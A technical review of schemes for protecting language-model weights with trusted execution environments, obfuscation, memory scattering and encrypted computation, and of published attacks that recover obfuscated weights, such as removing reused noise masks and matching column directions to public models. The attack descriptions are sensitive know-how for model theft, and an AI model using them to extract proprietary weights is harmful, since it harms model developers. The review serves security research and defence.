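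TSQP, from 2025, adapts the approach to quantised networks, which store parameters as small whole numbers and use a scale factor to convert each group back to its real size. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, TSQP releases the weights divided by a secret scale, so it too is a form of column scaling. Quantised networks already apply scale factors, so the recovery presumably adds little work. The adjustment reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found losses of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on three image networks when they ran a version of TSQP with ordinary decimal arithmetic.

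Scaling, permutation and sparse masks all leave statistical traces of the original weights, and Xiong and colleagues showed that an attacker with a similar public model can exploit them. Their defense, LoRO, uses a low-rank mask because it changes nearly every weight, as a fully random mask does, but needs far fewer secret numbers. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-2 mask needs about 16,000 instead of 16.8 million. LoRO also builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces their total memory from gigabytes to megabytes but makes them somewhat less random, since the masks of different layers are related. Xiong and colleagues report that, on Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone, a model protected by LoRO took 1.49 times as long to answer as an unprotected one.

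ArrowCloak starts from a geometric weakness of scaling and permutation. If each column of *W* is an arrow, scaling makes the arrow longer or shorter and permutation gives it a new place in the list, but neither changes its direction. In the worked example, the column (2, 4) became (10, 20), which points exactly the same way. *Game of Arrows*, the 2025 paper that introduced ArrowCloak, used such directions to break the earlier lightweight schemes. ArrowCloak turns every arrow by adding a multiple of a secret vector *v* to it, and only then shuffles the columns:

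*O(W) = (WD₁ + v1ᵀD₂)Π*,

where *1ᵀ* is a row of ones and *D₁* and *D₂* hold two secret numbers for each column. With the same *W* as before, let *D₁* be (2, 5), *D₂* be (3, 4) and *v* be (2, 1). The scaled columns are (2, 6) and (10, 20). Adding three times *v* to the first and four times *v* to the second gives (8, 9) and (18, 24), which point in new directions. For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (42, 17) after the swap. The TEE swaps the numbers back, multiplies the input by *v* to get 3, and subtracts 9 and 12. This leaves (8, 30), and dividing by 2 and 5 gives (4, 6).

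The mask needs one extra product per token, *Xv*, however many columns there are. But all the columns receive multiples of the same vector, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) exploits this regularity to break the scheme. ArrowCloak also saves less time than LoRO appears to. On an SGX machine, ArrowCloak reduced the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model in the TEE. The two papers used different baselines, so the gap may reflect their test machines as much as the designs.

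### Training the secrets separately

Wang, Guan and colleagues, who presented the *SLIM* design at ICML in 2026, describe existing obfuscation schemes as either slow or insecure. TEESlice avoids the need to disguise weights by never sending private ones to the accelerator. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier designs to developers training a public model on private data before deciding which parts to protect. By then, training has spread private information through all the weights, so no small part contains all of it.

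TEESlice divides the model before training. A public model serves as the backbone, and its weights never change, so the GPU can use them in plaintext. The developer adds private pieces, called slices, and trains only these on the private data. The slices start out fairly large so that the model can learn the task well, and pruning then removes as much of them as possible without reducing accuracy below a set threshold. Only the slices run in the TEE.

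For language models, the slices use LoRA, a common method of adapting a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each of several large ones. The adapted layer computes *XW + (XA)Bᵀ*. The GPU does the large multiplication with the public *W*, and the TEE does the small ones with the secret *A* and *B*. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in LoRO, which instead uses the thin matrices to hide a secret *W*.

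Li, Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice is as secure as running the whole model in the TEE, with about a tenth of the computation other partitioned designs need. The security claim is convincing for the public backbone, because a thief who copies it gets only what was already free to download. They also report no loss of accuracy, which is less certain. In Mao and colleagues' tests on image networks, TEESlice scored up to 4.5 percentage points higher than the original model in one case and 3.2 points lower in another.

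Like the partial encryption described earlier, this approach suits a company that has adapted an open model. It does not help a company that trained its model from scratch, which has no public backbone to leave exposed. It also requires the developer to retrain the model, whereas the obfuscation schemes work on a finished one. Data must still travel between the GPU and the TEE at every slice. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the resulting delay excessive and protected only the more sensitive slices, which again requires deciding which weights are safe to expose.

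### Two exchanges per request

Most of the designs above repeatedly return to the TEE because of the non-linear steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) that a one-time pad survives only linear operations, such as matrix multiplication, so the TEE has to remove the pad before each activation function and apply a new one afterwards. Amulet (Mao and colleagues, December 2025) instead keeps the data disguised from the first layer to the last. The TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the entire model, and the TEE decodes the output.

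Amulet multiplies each weight matrix by a secret random matrix on both sides. For layer *i*, the untrusted side receives

*Q⁻¹ᵢ₋₁ Wᵢ Qᵢ*.

The input arrives as *PXQᵢ₋₁*, where *P* is another secret matrix. In the product, *Qᵢ₋₁* and its inverse cancel, leaving *P(XWᵢ)Qᵢ*. The next layer can take this directly as input because its weights begin with the inverse of *Qᵢ*.

We can leave out *P* and apply the masks to the small matrix from before. If *Q₀* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and *Q₁* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the disguised weights have the rows (−6, −4) and (10, 7). The input (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), and the GPU returns (14, 10). Multiplying by the inverse of *Q₁* gives (4, 6). Unlike scaling and permutation, these masks mix rows with other rows and columns with other columns, so the original directions no longer appear in the disguised weights.

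The masks are as dense as the random matrix *R*, which saved no computation, but they are practical here because each layer's normal multiplication also removes the previous layer's mask. During inference, the TEE has to handle masks only at the model's input and output.

Activation functions work on one number at a time, so they need special treatment when dense masks have mixed the numbers together. They still work on permuted data, because shuffling a list and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then shuffling. Amulet therefore replaces the dense masks with secret permutations before each activation. It first expands the data so that many randomly scaled copies stand in for each number and the real values are never exposed. After the activation, it shrinks the data and restores the dense masks. The GPU does all this with four extra matrix multiplications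 per activation.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with SGX and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super GPU. Protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as unprotected ones, and the GPT-2 language models took about 2.9 times as long. Protected models were still 8 to 9 times as fast as models run entirely in the TEE. The extra matrices take up space, and one image network grew from 223 to 677 MB. The largest language model they tried, GPT-2-xl, has about 1.5 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the 8 GB model from the first section.

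The tests used classification, which takes a single pass through the model. A chatbot needs a new pass, and therefore two exchanges, for every token, which is still far fewer than TransLinkGuard's 155. Preparing the fresh masks is a bigger obstacle, since it took 0.72 seconds per pass for GPT-2-small, which has only about 124 million parameters. Mao and colleagues suggest preparing them while the device is idle, but a 100-token answer would use up masks that took more than a minute to prepare.

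### Amulet's security argument

The other designs are supported by experiments in which particular attacks fail, whereas Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the mutual information between the weights and everything the attacker observes is zero. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, so zero would mean the attacker learns nothing about the weights, however much computing power they have.

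The core of the proof is short. The attacker sees *Q⁻¹WS*, where *Q* and *S* are secret. For any candidate *W′* that the attacker considers, some other pair of masks would have produced exactly the same numbers. If all masks are equally likely, the observation gives no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Fresh random masks on the data keep later requests from adding anything. The proof assumes that:

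- the masks are secret, independent of one another and uniformly random among all invertible matrices
- the TEE makes new pads and permutations for every inference and never reuses them
- the TEE leaks nothing through side channels
- the user receives only the final label or token, and not the scores behind it

The last condition matters because full scores would allow the attack that Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's last layer. A customer who receives only labels can still train a surrogate model on them, which is outside the scope of the proof.

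The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. No uniform distribution exists over all invertible matrices of real numbers, just as none exists over the whole number line. Amulet instead draws the entries of its masks from between −1 and 1. This makes some masks more likely than others, so the disguised weights reveal some information about the originals. For example, doubling every weight in *W* doubles every number in *Q⁻¹WS*.

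The masks are not fully independent either. An attention block adds its input to its output, so both must have the same mask, *N*. By Mao and colleagues' formulas, the GPU's memory holds *N⁻¹W_vS* and *S⁻¹W_oN*, where *W_v* and *W_o* are two of the block's weight matrices. Anyone who multiplies these gets *N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N*, because *S* cancels. Multiplying a matrix by *N⁻¹* on the left and *N* on the right doesn't change its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that partly characterise it, so an attacker can calculate the eigenvalues of *W_vW_o* exactly. This leaks some information about the attention block, but not nearly enough to reconstruct the two matrices.

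## How obfuscated weights have been recovered

Since 2025, several research teams have undone the obfuscation described above and rebuilt the protected model on the untrusted side, exactly or nearly exactly, without breaking into a TEE. Their attacks assume that the attacker owns the device and can record everything that passes between the TEE and the accelerator. One attack exploits the random noise that hides the data, and the others exploit the obfuscated weights.

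### Noise from a small stock

TransLinkGuard's TEE hides data with random noise *m*, its one-time pad, and must later subtract the noise's effect, *mW_b*. Calculating *mW_b* is slow. Saini, Jiang and Liu of Rutgers University measured the delay in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *W_b* has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns and takes up 224 MB in the number format the scheme needs. Multiplying by it took the TEE more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token for all 32 layers. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds to appear.

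A designer can avoid this by storing a few noise vectors, *n₁* to *n_K*, together with their effects. For each request, the TEE draws random coefficients *α₁* to *α_K* and combines both lists in the same way:

*m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K*

*mW_b = α₁(n₁W_b) + … + α_K(n_K W_b)*

With *K* = 10, this took 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and the wait for the first token fell to 3.61 seconds. With eight requests at a time, throughput rose from 0.5 to 18.6 tokens per second.

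The TEE draws new coefficients each time, so the same mask practically never occurs twice. But every mask is a combination of the same ten vectors, which makes the masks predictable in a way that truly random noise is not. Suppose the data has only three numbers and the TEE stores two noise vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). With coefficients *a* and *b*, the mask is (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). If the data is (5, 7, 4), an observer sees (5 + *a*, 7 + *b*, 4 + *a* + *b*). Adding the first two numbers and subtracting the third always gives 8, the same as for the unmasked data, because *a* and *b* cancel.

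At full size, each mask has 14,336 numbers but varies in only 10 dimensions, so 14,326 independent combinations of this kind pass through unmasked. The attacker doesn't know the stored vectors, but needs only about ten samples of the noise to work out which dimensions it occupies. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length one that span those dimensions, the matrix

*C = I − QQᵀ*

turns every possible mask into zero and leaves most of the data intact. Once the noise is gone, the attacker can see where each number went and so learn the secret permutation. With the permutations for every layer, the attacker can put all the weights back in their original order.

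| Model | Numbers in each mask | Time to recover one layer's permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

At these rates, the attack would take a little over three hours for the 8B model's 32 layers and about nine days for the 405B model's 126 layers. A second, smaller permutation in each layer would add to these times. The attack program used a single thread, but the work is easy to divide among many.

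Storing more noise vectors doesn't help much. The attack still always succeeded, and its running time grew only in proportion to *K*. A TEE with 128 MB of memory also has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer. Saini and colleagues tried having the TEE combine a random selection of the stored vectors each time, but the attack still worked with more samples.

### How realistic the noise attack is

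Saini and colleagues ran the speed tests on a real server with SGX and an NVIDIA A100 GPU, but they ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols. This makes little difference to the algebra, because the noise has the same structure in a simulation as on a real chip. They report that the rebuilt Llama model scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

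A simulation can't show whether a real product would detect the attack. The attacker has to feed the TEE more than 14,000 artificial inputs for each layer of the 8B model, and a TEE could be programmed to detect them and stop responding. Saini and colleagues did not analyse such defences, but they expect monitoring to make the attack harder without removing the flaw.

The attack also depends on the shortcut, which differs somewhat from what TransLinkGuard proposed. It fails if the TEE uses each precomputed mask only once, but single-use masks require a lot of storage and time to prepare. At the sizes above, one mask and its effect take about 74 KB per layer, or 2.4 MB per token for the whole 8B model. A thousand tokens would use up 2.4 GB of masks, and the TEE would need more than half an hour of idle time to replace them. A trusted server could supply them instead, as Saini and colleagues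 suggest, but then the model would need a network connection. The criticism of TransLinkGuard therefore seems fair for a device that has to work on its own, though it applies to a likely implementation rather than to the published design.

The same shortcut weakens a different protection in Soter and TSQP. Their TEEs check the accelerator's calculations by mixing test inputs, whose correct answers are known, into the real data. The test inputs are combinations of a small fixed set, ten in Soter's case. An attacker can therefore recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the other results, though this doesn't reveal the weights.

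### Columns that keep their direction

The attacks on the disguised weights rely on the fact that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job, changes a model's behaviour a good deal but barely changes the direction of the columns in its weight matrices. *Game of Arrows* measures this with the cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The average distance from a fine-tuned column to the public column it started from was 0.0006, compared with 0.80 to the next most similar public column.

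Scaling and permuting columns leaves each column's direction unchanged, so anyone with the public model can match each disguised column to its original. This attack, ArrowMatch, returned more than 99.9% of the columns to their original positions. The attackers then estimated each column's length from the public model and trained the resulting model on less than 1% of the original training data.

They tried it on five schemes, including Soter, TSQP, ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard. Their surrogate models were on average 1.64 to 1.68 times as accurate as surrogates built without the protected weights, compared with 1.70 times for attackers who had completely unprotected weights. TSQP resisted the attack slightly better than the others because its developers train the released weights to differ from the public model, but large differences make the model less accurate.

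ArrowCloak, the defence proposed in the same paper, reduced the advantage from 1.65 to 1.10. But attacks published in 2026 defeated both ArrowCloak and LoRO, which also uses a low-rank mask.

### Why combining the disguises doesn't help

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on every scheme built from the four low-compute disguises. They could treat these schemes together because each reduces to the form *(W + S + L)DΠ*, with one sparse mask *S*, one low-rank mask *L*, one scaling *D* and one permutation *Π*.

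The proof works by reordering the disguises so that those of the same kind can be merged. Shuffling the columns and then scaling them gives the same result as scaling them first, with the factors in a different order, and then shuffling (*ΠD = D′Π*). Scaling a matrix that already has a low-rank mask gives *(W + L)D = WD + LD*, and *LD* is still a low-rank mask because scaling columns doesn't increase a matrix's rank. After enough of these steps, all the permutations have merged into one, as have the scalings and the masks of each type. ArrowCloak, for instance, releases *(WD₁ + v1ᵀD₂)Π*, which equals *(W + L)D₁Π* if *L* is *v1ᵀD₂D₁⁻¹*.

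In this formula, *D* and *Π* never blend two columns, so each released column still comes from a single original column.

The sparse mask leaves most columns unchanged. NNSplitter, one of the schemes tested, changes about 0.002% of the entries, or roughly one entry for every twelve columns in a matrix with 4,096 rows. A denser mask affects more columns but still changes only a small part of each, which usually isn't enough to change the column's direction much. Changes large enough to do that would probably stand out when the attacker compares the column with the public version.

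A low-rank mask changes almost every entry, but only along a few directions. In the previous section's example, the mask's columns were all multiples of (1, 2), so masking doesn't change twice a column's first number minus its second, which is −1 and 0 for the two columns. A rank-2 mask on columns of 4,096 numbers leaves 4,094 dimensions unchanged. Reused noise has the same weakness, but there it affects the data instead of the weights.

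The attacker still has to find which directions the mask occupies. Many schemes make this easier by periodically changing their secret keys, which gives the attacker several versions of the same weights under different masks. The attacker can then compare the versions to separate the weights, which stay the same, from the masks, which change. Collapse does this with four versions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can make theft easier, although designers do it for security.

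An attacker needs only one obfuscated version of a model to break ArrowCloak. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, published a month before Collapse, describes an attack called ArrowRevelio. Over hundreds of columns, the direction of the shared vector *v* becomes by far the strongest pattern in the matrix. The attack estimated this direction to within 0.032 degrees in the three models where the error was measured. It then removed the direction, matched the columns to the public model and recovered at least 99.92% of the permutation in each of six tests. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. It needs no training data or queries to the protected model.

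ArrowCloak could use more than one shared vector, but the cost rises quickly:

| Shared vectors | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE's correction work, compared with doing the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The test had two possible answers, so 48.1% is close to chance. By then, however, the TEE is doing as much arithmetic as it would if it did these multiplications without the accelerator.

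### The failed proof of hardness

*Game of Arrows* also argues mathematically that ArrowCloak is secure, by connecting the scheme to learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and have built encryption methods on it.

To prove that a scheme is at least as hard to break as learning with errors is to solve, one has to show that any method for breaking the scheme would also solve learning with errors. *Game of Arrows* does the reverse by rewriting ArrowCloak's equation in the notation of learning with errors, which doesn't show that the equation is hard to solve. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, the conversion to whole numbers also introduces a scaling mistake, and the supposedly random parts of the equation all depend on the same weights.

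*Game of Arrows* requires the errors to follow a bell curve and have at least a certain spread. In the experiments, all 73 protected layers of the BERT model met both conditions, but ArrowRevelio still recovered every column's position.

### How good the copies were

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-base, the image model ViT-Base, and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The attackers had up to 1% of the data for each task. The table shows average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

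| Protection | Surrogate started from the disguised weights | Surrogate after Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP (scaling) | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (permutation) | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (three disguises) | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four disguises together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

Attackers reached 91.1% with full access to the weights and 62.5% with only the public model and the same small amount of data. Combining all four obfuscation methods lowered the attackers' result by about half a percentage point compared with using a single method.

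The middle column helps explain why these schemes looked safe. Designers often tested them by training a surrogate directly from the disguised weights, as TransLinkGuard's designers did. Such a surrogate performs worse than one made from the public model alone.

The experiments cover less than the proof does, and the largest model tested had only 1.54 billion parameters. Greater size alone is unlikely to protect a model, because a low-rank mask covers an even smaller share of a wider matrix. Lining up the columns does take longer, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the matrix's width.

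All the tasks were classification, in which the model picks one label from a short list. A copy can classify well and still write worse text than the original, because small errors can build up over a long answer. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* similarly reports that rebuilt image generators produced the same main subjects as the originals but different accessories and backgrounds. The noise attack doesn't have this problem because it recovers the exact weights.

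Zhou and colleagues also applied each scheme's weight transformation without the rest of the system, and ran most tests only once. In their main tests, the sparse mask stayed the same while the other secrets changed. They describe how the attack could work if the mask changed too, but report no measurements for that case.

The 62.5% baseline depends on the attackers having little data. A rival with many training examples of its own could do better starting from the public model, so it would gain less by stealing the weights.

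### Models trained from scratch

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all assume that the developer fine-tuned a public model, and that the attacker can identify and download it. If a company trained its model from scratch, the attacker has no public original to match the columns against. *Game of Arrows* acknowledges that the lightweight schemes it attacks "may also be viable" in this situation.

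Part of Collapse would still work without a public model, because it lines up the different versions and removes the low-rank mask by comparing them. The attacker would be left with the weights in an unknown order and at unknown scales, with some entries still altered by the sparse mask. It is not known how useful those weights would be. The way consecutive layers have to fit together might reveal the order, but none of the three papers reports an attempt to recover it without a public model.

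A model also counts as trained "from scratch" only if no unobfuscated copy of a closely related model exists. If the company published an earlier version of the same model, or someone stole one, an attacker could use that copy as the reference. A related model that the company trained separately would probably not work, because its columns started from different random numbers.

The noise attack needs no reference model, so a TransLinkGuard model trained from scratch would be as exposed to it as any other if its TEE reused a small set of noise vectors. A developer who trains from scratch has more reason to worry about how the TEE generates its noise than about column directions.

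### The designers' answers

So far, designers have mainly responded to these attacks by proposing new schemes. The clearest case is LoRO, which Xiong and colleagues proposed to fix leaks in earlier schemes, because four of its five designers had also worked on TSQP. Collapse brought surrogates of LoRO models to 90.6%, slightly above the figure for TSQP.

Zhou and colleagues' attack relies on each released column coming from a single original column, so they propose a scheme that blends columns in small groups, usually pairs. For the earlier matrix with columns (1, 3) and (2, 4), the TEE could release their sum, (3, 7), and twice the first plus three times the second, (8, 18). Neither points in the same direction as an original column. For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (10, 26), and the TEE recovers the correct result, (4, 6), by computing 3 × 10 − 26 = 4 and 26 − 2 × 10 = 6.

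The scheme blends the rows in the same way, so the full disguise is

*O(W) = M_X⁻¹ (W + S + L) M_W*,

where *M_X* and *M_W* are secret mixing matrices that are almost entirely zeros. The TEE multiplies the input by *M_X* before sending it, which cancels the inverse on the left, and removes *M_W* from the result. The idea is close to Amulet's, but Amulet's masks blend all the rows and columns instead of a few at a time.

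Against this scheme, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as without the weights. On one task, however, the surrogate of the smaller Qwen model scored 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights, so those weights may still have revealed some useful information. In other tests, using the disguised weights made the surrogate worse, which lowered the average.

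The extra computation appears moderate. For one block of BERT-base, disguising took 139 milliseconds, about twice ArrowCloak's 67. The total time was still slightly lower, at 903 milliseconds compared with 923, mainly because data transfers happened to be faster in that test.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. They used Collapse with no changes to the attack or its settings, and left attacks aimed at the mixing matrices to future work. ArrowCloak had also done well against the attack it was designed to stop, but was broken after about a year. In the new scheme, each column still combines only a few original columns, which an adapted attack might be able to exploit.

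## Protection without a trusted environment

Partitioned execution still needs a small TEE to undo the disguise. Other defences do all of the model's arithmetic outside the TEE. They range from rearranging the parameters in memory, which adds almost no overhead, to computing on encrypted numbers, which gives the strongest guarantee but is at least a thousand times slower than ordinary inference.

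### Scattering the parameters in GPU memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant for a developer who rents GPUs in someone else's data centre and runs its own software on them. The developer trusts that software but not the hardware around it. An attacker might put a probe on the PCIe bus, or read the GPU's memory from another machine or GPU connected to the same equipment. Either way, the attacker gets raw bytes without a record of where each tensor is stored.

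On an ordinary server, the attacker hardly needs those records, because PyTorch and vLLM put the parameters in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in the order in which the model uses them. Someone who knows the architecture can work out where each tensor begins and ends.

CloakLM disrupts this layout when the model loads. It sends the layers to the GPU in random order, so the traffic on the PCIe bus no longer follows the model's structure. It also scatters the model's 2 MB pages across the GPU's physical memory and can reshuffle them while the model runs. Finally, it fills the bus's idle capacity with meaningless transfers, which slow down anyone copying data over it.

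The serving software can still find its data because it uses only virtual addresses. Whenever CloakLM moves a page, it updates the page tables, so each tensor stays contiguous in virtual memory. The change takes about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM.

For the 8 GB model from the first section, a thief who dumps the GPU's memory would get all the parameters in plaintext, spread across nearly 4,000 pages in random order. In a matrix with 4,096 one-byte parameters per row, a single page can hold 512 complete rows.

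Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against a thief who knows the architecture and has one correct input-output pair. Their attack joined neighbouring pages into segments, then tried the segments in different orders until the model gave the right output. In about eight hours, the attack rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB with it.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the attack relied on trying different page orders. The 32 pages of a 64 MB model can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways, so such a search was bound to fail. A better attack would use the contents of the pages. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, recovered the exact order of a small network's 96 shuffled layers from about 10¹²² possible arrangements. Park first paired the layers that belonged together, because multiplying the matrices of a true pair gave a recognisable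 pattern. He then put the pairs in a rough order and swapped neighbouring pairs whenever this brought the network's outputs closer to the known ones.

Park's task was easier than a CloakLM attacker's would be, because his layers were whole, the network had only about 450,000 parameters, and he had 10,000 examples of its behaviour. But the puzzle shows that a huge number of possible orders is poor evidence of security. If the stolen model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief could probably match each page to the public weights, much as ArrowMatch matched columns. Jain and colleagues tested neither this approach nor Park's.

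Their test of bus snooping was even more limited, because they simulated the probe in software and used a small classifier as the victim. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes, which offers little protection when a model stays in memory for months.

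CloakLM adds very little overhead. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in generation when reshuffles were at least 1,000 steps apart. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra bus traffic adds about 9 seconds to loading an 8-billion-parameter model.

None of this helps against a customer who controls the GPU driver. The driver manages the page tables, so the customer can look up where each page went and put the pages back in order. Having PyTorch save the tensors to a file is even easier. Jain and colleagues exclude such attackers, and the developer has to trust the host's operating system, hypervisor, drivers and firmware. One attack in their tests uses a modified driver, but on a different machine from the one running the model. They fairly describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM makes most sense as an extra obstacle on rented servers, including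 those with GPU confidential computing, which leaves the parameters unencrypted in GPU memory.

### Restricting who can read the decrypted model

Another approach is to decrypt the model in a trusted component, then let only approved programs read the result. Thistle, a company that makes security software for connected devices, describes such a design in its documentation:

1. A loader passes the encrypted model to a small application in TrustZone, which holds the key.
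2. The application decrypts the model into a buffer in the memory of the Linux kernel. The loader never has the plaintext.
3. When a program asks to read the buffer, an added kernel module checks the program's digital signature and refuses access if the signature isn't valid.
4. The approved inference program opens the buffer as if it were an ordinary file, and runs the model outside TrustZone.

Thistle labels its code example "hypothetical usage" and gives no timings. The design should slow the model only while it loads, because the program works with plaintext after that.

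The signature check stops other programs on the device, including malware without special privileges. It doesn't stop an administrator on a normal Linux system, who could attach a debugger to the inference program or load a kernel module that reads the buffer. Thistle therefore requires five further protections:

| Protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Lets the device start only a signed system |
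| dm-verity | Detects changes to the system's files |
| Forced module signing | Makes the kernel refuse unsigned modules |
| Kernel lockdown | Stops even an administrator from reading kernel memory |
| Strictest debugging setting | Stops programs from attaching debuggers to one another |

Thistle warns that without these, a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check. Even with all of them in place, an attacker who runs code inside the kernel can still bypass the check. The buffer and the module that guards it are both part of the kernel, so this attacker can read the parameters directly. Secure boot guarantees that the device started with the right kernel, but an intruder can exploit a bug in that kernel later. An attacker could also exploit a bug in the approved inference program, which has permission to read the model.

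In Thistle's design, TrustZone protects the key, and the trusted computing base includes the whole Linux kernel. TrustZone protects much less here than in TZ-LLM, which locks Linux out of the memory before decrypting anything. A thief who copies the buffer holding the decrypted model gets the current version, but not the key needed to decrypt the next one.

The design can stop the device's owner only if someone else controls secure boot. A manufacturer can lock a camera or a medical device so that the buyer can't install another kernel, but a customer who administers their own server can turn these protections off.

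### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers that it can't read. If *Enc(x)* is the encrypted form of *x*, anyone can compute

*Enc(x) + Enc(y) = Enc(x + y)* and *w · Enc(x) = Enc(wx)*

without the key. In systems for language models, the customer encrypts the prompt and sends it to the developer's server. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer, which only the customer can decrypt.

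This hides the prompt from the developer but doesn't encrypt the parameters. Nearly all such systems, including *Cerium*, which runs these calculations on several GPUs, keep the parameters in plaintext on the server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) even treats them as public in its security analysis. The customer can't copy the parameters because they never leave the developer's server. If the developer shipped the same system to the customer, the parameters would be unprotected.

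A developer could encrypt the parameters as well, which *FHEON* (2025) mentions but does not pursue. The server would then have to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers, which is much slower. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) put the slowdown at about a factor of ten, and pointed out that the network would then work with only one key. If that key belonged to the developer, the customer's machine would produce answers that the customer couldn't read, so the developer or a TEE would have to decrypt every token.

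Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can hide both the prompt and the parameters by splitting each secret number into shares held by different parties. A weight of 7 might become 12 and −5, and neither share reveals the weight. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3, and the results, 36 and −15, add up to 21.

If the other number is also secret, the parties need some preparation. They start with shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of the product *ab*. To multiply *w* by *x*, they reveal only *d = w − a* and *e = x − b*, which give nothing away because *a* and *b* are random. Each party can then calculate its share of

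*wx = ab + db + ea + de*.

With *w* = 7, *x* = 3, *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the differences are 5 and −2, and the formula gives 10 + 25 − 4 − 10 = 21. The same formula works for matrices, so a matrix multiplication takes only one exchange of messages.

In the two-party version, the customer learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal, and the developer learns nothing about the prompt. A three-party version can be faster, but it protects nothing if the parties pool their shares, as a customer who owned all the machines could. Most protocols also assume that everyone follows the rules, though a customer who wants to steal the model has an obvious reason to cheat. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and finds that 55 make this assumption, while only four defend against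 a party that cheats.

### Why softmax and normalisation are slow

Two steps that take almost no time in ordinary inference are expensive with encrypted data. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1:

*softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))*

Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of their typical size, and calculating that measure requires a square root. CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme these systems use, can only add and multiply, so it cannot directly compute exponentials, divisions or square roots.

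Designers replace these functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. But a polynomial is accurate only over a limited range, and a wider range requires a longer polynomial. Fan and colleagues show that the length can grow in proportion to the width of the range. A few unusually large numbers inside the model therefore slow the calculation for all the others. Fan and colleagues shrink these large numbers by transforming the weights in advance.

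Long polynomials also bring each encrypted number closer to its limit on multiplications, after which the server has to refresh it through a slow operation called bootstrapping. In MPC, the overhead comes from communication, since softmax takes many rounds of messages while a matrix multiplication takes one.

Matrix multiplication still matters in large models. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the longest chain of dependent work for Llama-3-8B consisted mainly of large matrix products in attention and repeated bootstrapping in softmax and normalisation.

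### How fast encrypted inference has become

Zhu and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption for CryptoTensors because a model with about 100 million parameters took several minutes per pass. That figure is out of date. THOR, a 2025 system, took about 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model of roughly this size. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the average to 2.36 minutes per input. By November 2026, TurboFHE took 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU and less than 5 seconds on eight H100s.

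Larger models are slower but now feasible. The first two systems in the table only process a prompt, and the others generate text. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) sped up generation by storing the encrypted results for earlier tokens. The MPC figures are from Das and colleagues' survey.

| System | Method | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 85.3 s for 128 tokens on one GPU, 21.6 s on eight |
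| Fan and colleagues' system | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 366.4 s for 128 tokens on one GPU |
| Cachemir | Homomorphic | 8 billion | Under 100 s per new token |
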